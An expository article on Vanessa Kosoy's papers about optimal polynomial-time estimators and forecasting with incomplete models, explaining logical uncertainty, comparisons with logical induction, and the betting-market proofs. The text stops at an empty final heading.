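# Vanessa Kosoy's papers on optimal polynomial-time estimators and forecasting with incomplete models

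## The two problems: too little computing time and a world too complex to model

Probability theory is the standard mathematical tool for reasoning under uncertainty. Its Bayesian form treats a probability as a degree of confidence, which new observations raise or lower. The theory requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of what it knows, and the reasoner is guaranteed to learn from experience only if its starting hypotheses include the true description of the world. No actual reasoner can meet either requirement. Vanessa Kosoy worked on relaxing both as a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Her *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) defines the best guess available to a reasoner who lacks the time to work out the answer. Her *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) shows how a reasoner can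 learn true regularities of a world it cannot fully describe.

Kosoy posted the estimators paper on arXiv in August 2016. A month later, in *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) addressed the same shortage of computing time with an imaginary market in mathematical statements. The forecasting paper followed in May 2017. It uses the market idea too and, as MIRI pointed out in its *New paper* notice of June 2018, applies it to sequences of observations that need not involve logic. Kosoy last revised the forecasting paper in May 2019 and the estimators paper, by then with Alexander Appel as co-author, in June 2019.

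### A bet on a licence plate

Kosoy begins the 2016 paper with a bet. Two friends are walking when a car passes with the licence plate 7614829. The first friend claims that the number is composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers, and offers the second odds of 10 to 1. The first friend is not good at mental arithmetic and has almost certainly never seen the car, so the claim is a guess.

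Testing the number properly is too much to do in one's head, but some things are not. By the prime number theorem, a fraction of roughly 1/ln N of the whole numbers near N are prime, which here comes to about 0.06. The number is odd. Half of all whole numbers are even and (2 aside) none of those is prime, so primes are twice as common among the odd numbers. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and discarding the third of all numbers that are multiples of 3 raises the density of primes again, by a factor of 3/2. The last digit rules out divisibility by 5, which is worth another 5/4. Altogether:

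1/ln(7614829) × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 22%

Kosoy rounds the first factor before multiplying; without rounding, the result is about 24%. Both estimates justify the bet, which at 10 to 1 is worth taking whenever the chance of a prime exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Without the divisibility checks, the estimate would have been only 6%, and the walker should have declined. The walker accepts and loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

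The standard views of probability make it hard to say what the 22% was a probability of. Frequentists define probability as a long-run frequency, which doesn't help here because this number is composite every time anyone checks. Bayesians can assign a degree of confidence to a single fact, but classical Bayesian theory attributes all uncertainty to missing information. The digits on the plate already determine whether the number is prime, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1.

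Garrabrant and colleagues derive the same result from a basic law of probability: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, because the first statement is never true without the second. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain about the digit, even without computing it. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

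The walker has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about an answer that follows from what one already knows but that one has not had the resources to work out. More thinking can remove it, but can't reveal how an unseen coin landed. Logical uncertainty also arises outside number puzzles. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, a post that preceded logical induction, gives the example of a program that must choose between two sorting methods for a particular dataset. Running both would show which is faster, but would defeat the purpose of choosing.

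### Which questions deserve a probability

Most earlier work on the problem assigned probabilities to the sentences of a formal logical language. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined when such an assignment is *coherent*, meaning that it respects all the logical relations between sentences. Coherence is the wrong requirement for the walker. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains that a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the models of a theory, which are the structures in which its axioms hold. A provable sentence holds in every model, so it has probability 1. A coherent assignment therefore allows doubt only about sentences the axioms do not decide, which rules out doubt about the licence plates.

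Later proposals ran into computational problems. Marcus Hutter and co-authors defined an attractive distribution over sentences in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no algorithm can even approximate it. MIRI then reported two methods with narrower goals, though combining them looked difficult. One learns logical patterns. For example, it learns to assign "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" probabilities that add up to at most 1 before anyone has run the program. The other learns frequencies, such as the one-in-ten rate at which a given digit appears in π.

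Kosoy thinks it is not obvious that every sentence should have a probability. One of the three sentences she compares is "7614829 is prime." A bet on it can be settled by a known date, because we know in advance how long a direct test will take.

A bet on "There are no odd perfect numbers" is much harder to settle. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) If an odd one exists, finding it could take arbitrarily long, and if none exists, no search can confirm that. A proof might settle the bet, but only for people who are certain that the axioms behind it are consistent, and Kosoy notes that nobody can know beforehand whether there is a proof to find. The continuum hypothesis is an even harder case. It is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. There is no direct way to check it or its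 negation, and the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, so a bet on it would never be settled.

So Kosoy works with families of questions instead of sentences. Each question has a definite answer, and a probability distribution specifies how likely each question is to come up. An estimator assigns probabilities to the whole family at once, a feature highlighted in MIRI's *New paper* notice of December 2016. This makes better sense of the lost bet. Among numbers of about that size that pass the same three checks, a little under a quarter are prime, and one composite plate doesn't refute that. Kosoy acknowledges that her approach is limited in scope, since formal logic can express far more than most of the examples her theory handles.

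### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues kept all the sentences but changed the standard that the probabilities have to meet. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the sentence's probability on that day, so a price of 75 cents means 75%. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems in batches. Traders look at the history of prices and place orders. They can use any strategy, as long as a computer can produce their order for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

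Many of a trader's shares will never pay out, so the definition values the trader's holdings in every assignment of truth and falsity that is still compatible, by elementary logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader risks a bounded loss and makes unbounded gains. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that meets it.

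A logical inductor cannot price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, because a trader could exploit that price by buying one share a day. Until the theorem appears in the database, these shares might in principle all be worthless, so the trader risks a finite sum. After that, every purchase is a sure gain of 50 cents, and the trader's profit would grow without limit.

The criterion relaxes a requirement from an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's beliefs should never expose them to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Meeting that requirement in full again takes omniscience, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner does not can make a guaranteed profit. Garrabrant and colleagues forbid only exploitation that an efficient algorithm could carry out.

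This condition implies that if a computer can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* tends to $1, however long the proofs are. The price can approach $1 long before the deductive process reaches the theorem. If the price kept dipping below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at a dip, wait for the proof and collect the difference. Prices also come to reflect frequencies. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. In the limit of infinite time, the prices become coherent in Gaifman's sense.

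It is not obvious that such prices exist, because a sentence can refer to its own price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. Everyone should then buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there must then be a price at which it does neither. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and posts prices at which this trader has almost no reason to trade.

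They acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, has no way of selecting which questions are worth computing time, and has good properties only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

### Fast algorithms and honest guesses

Kosoy asks more of the reasoner's speed, and her definitions use three ideas from computer science and statistics.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the problem's size. If an algorithm takes k² steps on a problem of size k, doubling k quadruples the work. Trying every string of k binary digits takes 2ᵏ steps, which doubles with each added digit. Theorists use polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible", and by that standard the licence plate question is easy, because Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primality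 in 2002. An efficient algorithm can therefore give the answer, and the 22% is an estimate for a walker doing sums in their head. Kosoy's theory still uses intermediate probabilities for families of questions that are hard even for fast computers.

*Advice* is a string that an algorithm is given and doesn't have to compute. It may depend on the size parameters of the problem but not on the particular input. For example, an algorithm for testing k-digit numbers might be given a list of divisors worth trying, the same list for every k-digit number. The advice need not be computable. When it is, Kosoy suggests thinking of computing it as slow preparation that lets the algorithm answer quickly afterwards. An algorithm that uses no advice is *uniform*.

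To compare guesses one needs a score, and Kosoy uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Low scores are good. Someone whose real degree of confidence is p, but who states q, expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the term before it is zero only when q = p, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster honestly reports p. The walker who says 22% expects a score of about 0.17; saying 0 would raise it to 0.22 and saying 50% to 0.25. The squaring is essential, because if the penalty were the plain difference |q − outcome|, anyone with a confidence below one half would do best to announce 0. Squared error works equally well for numerical quantities, where the honest answer is an expected value.

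### A world larger than its forecaster

The problem in the 2017 paper would remain even with unlimited computing time. A forecaster watches an endless sequence of observations and repeatedly assigns probabilities to what comes next. A Bayesian forecaster does this using a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a complete probability measure over infinite sequences, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible course of events. The forecaster gives each hypothesis an initial weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict well.

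If the true measure is on the list, a setting statisticians call *realizable*, the method's forecasts are guaranteed to converge to those of someone who knows the truth. This is because a forecaster who gives the true measure an initial weight w gives every event at least w times its true probability, and so never treats a possible event as impossible. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this last property, *absolute continuity*, is also essentially necessary for such convergence.

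Real reasoners can hardly hope to have a hypothesis that describes the world completely. A Bayesian forecaster must compute the predictions of every hypothesis on its list, so it is more complex than any of them. The world is more complex still, because it contains the forecaster and much else.

A forecaster whose hypotheses all miss the full truth can end up wrong even about a part that one of them gets right. Suppose every even-numbered digit in a binary sequence copies the one before, while the odd-numbered digits come from a process too intricate to model, which produces a 1 nine times in ten. The forecaster has two hypotheses. Under the "exact copying" hypothesis, the copies never fail and the odd digits are tosses of a fair coin. Under the "biased" hypothesis, each odd digit is a 1 with probability 90%, but each copy also succeeds with probability only 90%. The biased hypothesis gains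 more on the odd digits than it loses on the copies, so its weight relative to the other grows by a factor of about 1.3 per pair of digits. Eventually the forecaster gives each copy a 90% chance of success, and continues to do so forever, even though copying never fails and one of its hypotheses was right about that from the start. A third hypothesis that combined exact copying with biased odd digits would fix this case, but a forecaster cannot count on having thought of the right combination.

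In the fully *unrealizable* setting, a forecaster assumes nothing about the true measure, so there is no particular regularity it could be sure to learn. Kosoy takes a middle position, using *incomplete models*, which are convex sets of probability measures. For example, "every even-numbered digit copies the one before" corresponds to the set of all measures on which the copying is certain, whatever they imply about the odd digits. A set is *convex* if mixing two members always gives another member. This set is convex because tossing a coin to choose between two processes that both copy faithfully gives a process that copies faithfully. A set containing just two coins, one with a 40% chance of heads and one with 60%, is not convex, because choosing between them at random gives 50%, but it becomes convex if it includes every coin from 40% to 60%. MIRI relates the idea to Knightian uncertainty,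 the economists' term for doubt that one cannot reduce to a single probability.

An incomplete model can be true even of a world too complex for anyone to model completely. Kosoy's forecaster uses a betting market to set its probabilities, and it only has to learn whichever models on its list are true.

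## Optimal polynomial-time estimators: definition, behaviour and existence

Kosoy's 2016 definition adapts a standard definition of conditional expectation. Suppose someone draws a question x at random and reveals only part of it. The conditional expectation of the answer f(x) is the average answer over all the questions that share the revealed part. It can also be defined as the guess with the least average squared error, or best Brier score, among those that use only the revealed part. Kosoy keeps this second definition but limits computing time instead of information, so her reasoner sees the whole question and has only polynomial time to work on it.

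### The definition

A *distributional estimation problem* is a pair (D, f). The bounded function f gives each question its answer, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 or 0. D is a family of probability distributions, one for each size of problem, that specify which questions are likely to come up. An efficient algorithm P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* for the problem if, for every efficient algorithm Q,

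E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε.

Here E is the average over questions of a given size and over any coin tosses the algorithms make, and ε is asymptotically small. The ε is unavoidable because a competitor can always store the right answers to finitely many questions. Kosoy uses several definitions of "asymptotically small", and the one in her existence theorems is loose.

An estimator's output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but clipping it to that range never makes it worse. An output of exactly 0 also doesn't guarantee that the answer is no, and this difference from ordinary probability is harder to remove. It arises because a squared penalty allows a few confident mistakes. A logarithmic penalty would not, but Kosoy says it creates other difficulties.

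### A game against an efficient adversary

Most of the proofs use a slightly stronger condition, which one can picture as a game. An efficient adversary S sees the question and P's estimate, and stakes a bounded amount on the direction of the error: a positive number if the estimate looks too high, a negative one if it looks too low. The adversary's winnings are the stake times the error, and the condition is that they average out to almost nothing:

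E[(P − f) · S] ≈ 0 for every efficient S.

The efficient algorithms can be pictured as a plane, and f as a point outside it. P is the point where the shortest line from f meets the plane, and that line is at a right angle to the plane.

An estimator that passes this test is optimal, with no loss of accuracy. For any competitor Q,

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(P − f)(Q − P)].

The last term is twice the winnings of an adversary who stakes Q − P, so it is negligible. The term before it is never negative. Q therefore cannot do noticeably better than P.

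The converse also holds, but with a larger allowance for error. Suppose an adversary whose stakes lie between −1 and 1 wins c per question on average. Subtracting c times the stake from each of P's estimates then lowers the average squared error by at least c². If P is optimal, no competitor can improve on it by more than ε, so c is at most √ε. For example, an allowance of 0.0001 in squared error becomes 0.01 in the game. The improved algorithm must also be given the size and sign of the correction, which can change with the size of the problem. Kosoy's theorem therefore assumes that algorithms get some advice, but at most a logarithmic amount.

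### When one half is the best possible guess

The simplest example comes from cryptography. A *one-way function* g is easy to compute, but an efficient algorithm given g(x) has almost no chance of recovering x. In the example, x and y are random k-bit strings, and g(x) and y are revealed. The question is whether the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd.

If g never sends two strings to the same value, then g(x) determines x, so g(x) and y determine the answer. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that any efficient algorithm that guessed this answer noticeably better than a coin toss could be used to invert g efficiently. Cryptographers call such an answer a *hard-core bit*.

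Kosoy proves that the constant guess 1/2 is an optimal estimator for it. The squared error of this guess is always 1/4. Suppose another estimator had an average squared error of 0.24 at every size. Tossing a coin with its estimate as the bias would then give the right answer at least 1 − √0.24, or about 51%, of the time. Goldreich and Levin's theorem rules out a constant advantage of one percentage point, as well as any advantage that shrinks only as fast as some fixed power of 1/k.

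All this assumes that one-way functions exist. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody has proved this, although most practical cryptography relies on it. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open in December 2026, according to the theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

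### Why the outputs deserve to be called probabilities

Kosoy argues that the outputs of optimal estimators can be called "probabilities" because they obey the laws of probability up to small errors. A low Brier score alone might not justify the word.

Optimal polynomial-time estimators are *calibrated*. If an estimator gives probabilities between 70% and 80% to a fraction α of all questions, the proportion of those questions whose answer is yes lies between 70% and 80%, give or take √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.1 for a band that holds a hundredth of the questions, so the true proportion may be anywhere from 60% to 90%. For a band that holds a quarter of them, the margin is only 0.02. If the estimates in a band were too high by β on average, a competitor could lower each of them by β and save αβ² in squared error. Optimality limits that saving to ε, so β can be at most √(ε/α).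 The competitor needs the value of β, so this result also assumes enough advice.

The same argument works for any group of questions that an efficient algorithm can pick out. With enough advice, an estimator remains optimal after an efficient adversary changes how often each question comes up, although ε grows if the adversary concentrates on rare questions. This matters because the person who builds an estimator may be wrong about how often people will ask each question.

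Estimates are additive. If P₁ and P₂ pass the adversary's test for f₁ and f₂, then P₁ + P₂ passes it for f₁ + f₂, because an adversary that cannot predict either error cannot predict their sum.

Textbooks often define conditional probability by the rule that the chance of A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Kosoy instead defines the conditional estimate separately, as the optimal estimate when every question comes from a set L, and then proves the rule in both directions. Multiplying an estimator for "x is in L" by a conditional estimator gives a joint estimator. Dividing a joint estimator by the estimator for L gives a conditional estimator, but a less accurate one. If L contains a hundredth of the questions, the allowance for error is a hundred times larger.

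The probabilities of independent events multiply, but independence is harder to define when the answers to both questions are already fixed. Informally, Kosoy's idea is that learning one answer should give no clue to the other that an efficient algorithm could use. She doesn't try to make this precise in general. She proves a product rule for two questions drawn separately, when an efficient algorithm can generate questions of the first kind, and questions of the second kind together with their answers. Seeing a solved example of the second kind then doesn't help with the first, because the algorithm could have generated a similar example.

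Problems whose questions can be generated together with their answers in this way are *samplable*. Someone who can generate these pairs may still be unable to answer a question given alone. Hard-core bits are samplable because whoever picks x and y can quickly compute both g(x) and the answer, even though nobody who sees only g(x) and y can do better than guess. The product rule therefore applies, and the best estimate of the probability that two separately drawn hard-core bits are both 1 is 1/4.

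Kosoy shows that two optimal estimators for the same questions give nearly the same numbers on average. If they could differ widely, it would be odd to call either number *the* probability. Suppose P and Q both pass the adversary's test. Their difference P − Q is efficient to compute, so neither estimator's error correlates with it. Subtracting one of these conditions from the other gives E[(P − Q)²] ≈ 0.

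This uniqueness extends to some questions with false premises. In formal logic a contradiction implies everything, so "what would follow if this composite number were prime?" has no useful answer. A conditional estimator still outputs a number when x lies outside L. Although the definition tests the estimator only inside L, it also constrains the outputs outside L if membership in L is hard to predict. For example, let L be the set of cases in which a hard-core bit is 1. If two conditional estimators agreed whenever the bit was 1 and disagreed whenever it was 0, their disagreement would reveal the bit. They must therefore nearly agree, on average, in both cases. The guarantee weakens as L becomes rarer or easier to rule out. Kosoy mentions decision theory as a possible use, because choosing an action involves asking what would happen if one took actions that one will not take.

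### Which problems have an estimator

None of this shows that optimal estimators exist. There might be an endless series of polynomial-time algorithms, each slower but slightly better than the last, with no best one.

Kosoy deals with this by adding a second parameter, k, which measures the computing resources available. The first measures the size of the question. The estimator's running time may grow polynomially in both. This suits the example of the walker with the licence plate, who could try more divisors given more time. But Kosoy concedes in a footnote that the example does not strictly fit her framework, because primality can be tested in polynomial time. She suggests replacing polynomial time with NC, a class of problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel, but does not pursue the idea.

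With a logarithmic amount of advice, every distributional estimation problem has an optimal estimator. For each question size and each k, the advice is the program with the lowest average squared error among all programs up to about log k bits long, when each runs for k steps. The estimator runs this program. Any competitor is also a program with some advice attached, so once k has grown by some polynomial amount, the competitor is among the candidates and the estimator does at least as well.

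That leaves a gap, because the competitor with resources k loses only to the estimator with *more* than k. Kosoy closes it using the fact that average squared error is bounded. The error cannot keep falling substantially every time k is raised to a fixed power, so at most stages the extra resources make little difference. Her definition of a small error ε therefore limits the sum of ε/(k log k) over all k, for each question size. This weighting counts the range from 10 to 100 about as heavily as the range from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. A competitor may be clearly ahead at some values of k, but the weighted total of its leads must be bounded.

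The limit on this total rises slowly with the question's size, n. An estimator can therefore perform badly until k is *quasi-polynomial* in n, meaning about 2 to the power (log n)ᵐ for some fixed m, and still count as optimal. By the same standard, a problem that takes quasi-polynomial time counts as solved with complete certainty. For n = 1,024 and m = 2, quasi-polynomial time is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ steps of an exhaustive search but still too many for any computer to carry out.

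The advice is the other weakness of the theorem, since for some problems no algorithm can compute it. Samplable problems avoid this. If a uniform algorithm generates the questions and answers, there is a uniform optimal estimator, and Kosoy describes it explicitly:

1. List every program of at most log₂(k + 2) bits, rounded down.
2. Generate a batch of sample questions with answers.
3. Run each program for k steps on each sample and average its squared errors.
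4. Run the program with the lowest average on the actual question.

The sampled answers need only be right on average, because their noise adds the same amount to every program's expected score and so does not change their ranking. With k = 1,022 and answers between −1 and 1, the procedure tries 2,047 programs on 200 samples. It remains optimal against competitors with logarithmic advice, because the list of all short programs already includes every piece of advice of that length.

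Kosoy relates the method to empirical risk minimization, the statistical practice of choosing the hypothesis that best fits the data, and to Leonid Levin's universal search, which also works through all programs. Like universal search, the method is impractical. Testing those 2,047 programs, none longer than ten bits, takes up to 418 million steps. Considering programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would require k to be around 2¹⁰⁰.

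Some problems have no uniform optimal estimator. Suppose that at size n the only question is whether the nth computer program ever halts. Always answering yes and always answering no are both efficient algorithms, and at every size one of them is right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both, so it has to be nearly right at almost every size. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide which programs halt. With one bit of advice per size, an estimator could give the right answer every time.

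The same argument extends to more ordinary questions through reductions, which translate the questions of one problem into those of another. Standard reductions do not preserve optimality. In the hard-core example, replacing x with g(x) leaves the answer unchanged but turns a question that a computer can answer exactly into one where 1/2 is the best guess. Kosoy therefore also requires an efficient way to sample the original questions that could have produced a given translation. Under this stricter definition, NP has a *complete* problem, meaning that an optimal estimator for it would provide one for every NP problem whose questions an efficient algorithm can generate.

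The complete problem, like every other problem, has an estimator with logarithmic advice. It has no uniform estimator unless randomized algorithms can solve, in quasi-polynomial time, every NP problem that has just one question per size, which few theorists expect. Kosoy leaves open whether a constant amount of advice would be enough. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic NP problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, was refuted in October 2026. The refutation does not affect the assumption that no such randomized algorithms exist, or the existence of one-way functions, because the new algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) still takes far longer than quasi-polynomial time.

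### Estimators and logical inductors

Kosoy's adversary resembles the traders in logical induction because both are efficient algorithms that bet against a stated probability. The two theories differ in what they assign probabilities to, how long that takes, and what they guarantee.

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including, as Garrabrant and colleagues stress, claims about its own probabilities. An optimal estimator covers only one family of questions. Kosoy says she also constructed systems of estimators for questions that depend on the estimators' own outputs, but left those results out of the paper.

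The estimator must answer in polynomial time, though finding its advice beforehand may be slow or impossible. It needs no advice if the problem is samplable with a uniform sampler. A logical inductor never needs advice, but the logical induction criterion restricts only the traders to polynomial time, so the market may take much longer to compute its prices.

An inductor's price for any provable sentence approaches $1, though possibly slowly. An estimator has no such guarantee for individual questions. It can stay confidently wrong about a rare question forever, as long as its average error over the whole distribution is close to the best that any efficient algorithm achieves. For hard-core bits, at least, this gap in average error is known to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/k.

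## Forecasting with incomplete models: the theorem and the betting market behind it

Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) sets no limit on computing time, unlike the estimators paper. Her forecaster receives one observation at a time. After each, it outputs a probability measure over all infinite sequences that begin with the observations so far, so it predicts the whole future and not just the next step. It starts from a list of incomplete models (convex sets of probability measures), several of which may be true at once.

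### Rules that leave part of the world open

Kosoy's first example is the copying rule already described, in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The other bits could be coin tosses, the digits of an uncomputable number, or the moves of an opponent who reads each forecast and tries to make the next one wrong.

Another example is a noisy sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2. With probability 0.3, it ignores the real state and reports one of the three values with equal probability. Each value therefore has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step, whatever process the sensor is watching. This model doesn't determine the next reading, but it rules out some forecasts. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 are compatible with it, for example, while 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 are not because the first is below 0.1.

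Researchers in online learning already had a method for combining "sleeping experts", predictors that make predictions only on some rounds. The repeated-bit rule fits that method if the goal is only to predict the next bit. Incomplete models can also represent partial claims about a single observation, such as the claim that the next number between 0 and 3 will be odd.

### The theorem

Let H be a countable set of incomplete models, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. For a model M in H, let Mₙ be what M still allows after n observations. When there are finitely many possible observations, Mₙ consists of the measures in M, each updated on the history in the ordinary way, together with their limits. Let Fₙ be the forecast at that point, and dₙ the distance from a forecast to the nearest measure in a set. Kosoy's Theorem 1 states that there is one forecaster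 F such that, for every M in H and every true measure μ in M,

dₙ(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0 as n → ∞, with μ-probability 1.

The forecaster therefore converges to every true model on its list, without being told which ones are true. The Bayesian forecaster described earlier settled on a 90% chance for copies that never failed. Kosoy's forecaster assigns each copy a probability that tends to 1, if the copying rule is on its list. If another model on the list correctly gives each remaining digit a 90% chance of being a 1, the forecaster converges to that model too, without anyone having to combine the two.

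The theorem doesn't guarantee good predictions of anything the true models leave unspecified. A forecaster whose list contains only the copying rule may predict the other digits badly forever.

### Why the distance has to be rescaled

Kosoy measures the distance between two forecasts with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. This is the largest difference between the two forecasts' averages for any quantity that depends on the sequence, provided the quantity is limited in size and in how sharply it varies from one sequence to another. The second limit requires a definition of distance between sequences.

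Suppose two sequences are at distance 1 if they first differ at the next observation, and the distance halves for each further step they agree. If this scale is fixed at the outset, then after 20 observations all the sequences that are still possible share their first 20 entries, so no two of them, and no two forecasts, are more than about a millionth apart. Every forecaster, however bad, would then "converge" to every model.

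Kosoy therefore rescales the distance after each observation. In the repeated-bit example she multiplies it by 2ⁿ, so that a difference at the next observation always counts as 1, a difference at the one after as 1/2, and so on. The theorem then implies that, for any fixed k, the forecast probability that the kth copy from now will succeed tends to 1. Other scales are possible, and the choice determines how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable. The scale has to be chosen in advance because the forecaster depends on it.

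This convergence is weaker than what a Bayesian forecaster achieves when the true measure is on its list. Bayesian forecasts converge in *total variation*, which compares the probabilities of all events, including those that depend on the entire future. A forecaster that gives each future copy an independent 99.9% chance of success is within 0.002 of the copying model on Kosoy's scale. But it gives probability 0 to the claim that every future copy will succeed, and the copying model gives that claim probability 1, so in total variation the two are as far apart as possible. The theorem allows the forecaster's doubt about each copy to shrink towards zero while it still gives probability 0 to the rule as a whole.

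### Prices at which nobody can win

The proof treats the forecast as a set of prices and shows that a forecaster can protect itself against gamblers. In the simplest case, the forecaster announces a probability p that a single bit will be 1. A gambler then buys s shares, each costing p and paying 1 if the bit is 1, where a negative s means selling. If y is the bit, the gambler's profit is s(y − p).

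Suppose the gambler follows the rule s = 0.7 − p. At a price of 0.5, the gambler buys 0.2 of a share and makes 0.1 if the bit is a 1. At 0.9, the gambler sells 0.2 of a share and makes 0.18 if the bit is a 0. At every price except 0.7, the gambler profits from one of the two outcomes. A forecaster who knows the rule can therefore rule out a loss only by announcing p = 0.7, where the stake is zero. If the true chance of a 1 is 70%, the gambler's expected profit at any other price is (0.7 − p)², the square of the forecaster's error.

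*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer 2018, first published in 2005) proved that the same defence works against any stake that varies continuously with the price. If the stake is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price. Otherwise, the forecaster announces 1 if the gambler buys at every price and 0 if the gambler sells at every price. Continuity is essential, as it is in logical induction.

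Kosoy's gamblers bet on whole sequences. A bet is a payout β(μ, x) that varies continuously with the forecast μ and the sequence x that actually occurs. The gambler pays the average payout according to μ, so at the forecaster's own probabilities the bet is fair. The profit is

β(μ, x) − E[β(μ, x′)], with x′ drawn from μ.

Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to find a forecast that makes this bet unwinnable. For each forecast μ, let K(μ) be the set of all measures that put all their weight on the sequences with the highest payout. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem guarantees that some μ belongs to its own K(μ). The average payout under this μ equals the highest payout, so the gambler pays that amount in advance and cannot come out ahead.

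In the one-bit example, the payout is (0.7 − p)y. When p is below 0.7, the payout is highest if the bit is 1, so K(p) contains only the forecast "certainly 1". When p is above 0.7, K(p) contains only "certainly 0". When p is exactly 0.7, the payout is zero for both outcomes, so K(p) contains every probability, including 0.7.

Kosoy had used the same fixed-point theorem, together with random advice strings, for her unpublished results on self-referential estimators. She suggests using systems of such estimators to model games between rational agents with limited computing time.

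### Budgets for infinitely many gamblers

The proof uses a separate gambler for each model and each degree of precision, so the forecaster must be protected against each of them. Adding up their bets and making the total unprofitable would not guarantee this, because one gambler's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited winnings.

Kosoy prevents this with budgets. A gambler with budget b bets freely until a bet could push its total losses past b. Kosoy scales that bet down to fit the budget, then stops the gambler. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good gambler needs, so she runs a copy of each gambler with every budget b = 1, 2, 3, … and multiplies that copy's bets by 1/b³. The copies of one gambler can then lose at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, in total. She also weights the gamblers by 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, so all of them together can lose at most π⁴/36,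 or about 2.71.

If one gambler could make unlimited profits while risking only a bounded loss, its weighted share of the profits would also be unlimited, and the others could offset at most 2.71 of it. The crowd would then make a net profit, which the forecaster's prices prevent. So on any sequence, a gambler whose possible losses stay bounded can only make a bounded profit. Kosoy's term for this is that the forecaster *dominates* every gambler on the list.

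### A gambler for each incomplete model

The proof still needs gamblers who profit whenever the forecast strays from a true model. Such a gambler is easy to find for the noisy sensor. If the forecaster gives the reading 2 a probability of only 0.02, a gambler can buy shares in that reading at a price of 0.02. Each share pays 1 with probability at least 0.1, so the expected profit is at least 0.08 per share, whatever the sensor is measuring.

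For other models, the Hahn–Banach separation theorem guarantees that a suitable bet exists. In two dimensions, the theorem means that a straight line can be drawn between a convex shape and a point outside it. Here the shape is the incomplete model, the point is the forecast, and the line corresponds to a bet with a higher average payout under every measure in the model than under the forecast. The gambler can therefore expect a profit without knowing which of those measures is true.

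The earlier pair of coins shows why convexity matters. One has a 40% chance of heads and the other has a 60% chance. If a forecaster says 50%, a bet on heads makes money with the second coin and loses money with the first, and a bet on tails does the reverse. No single bet makes money with both coins, so no gambler of this kind can push the forecaster away from 50%.

Kosoy also controls the size of the bets. Each gambler has a tolerance ε and stays out of the market while the forecast is within ε of the model. When the distance r is greater than ε, the gambler makes a bet of size at most r − ε, with an expected profit of at least r(r − ε)/2. The expected profit is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk.

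A favourable bet can still lose, so a gambler with many open bets could risk large losses before any of them paid out. The gambler therefore makes a new bet only when the old ones are nearly settled. Kosoy proves that, if the model is true, then with probability 1 the gambler's losses stay bounded, and the profit grows without limit if the total amount staked does. A dominant forecaster rules out unlimited profit, so the total staked must be finite. The bets therefore shrink to zero, which means the forecast ends up within ε of the model. Applying this argument to gamblers with tolerances ε of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shows that the distance between the forecast and the model goes to zero.

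### What Kosoy took from earlier work

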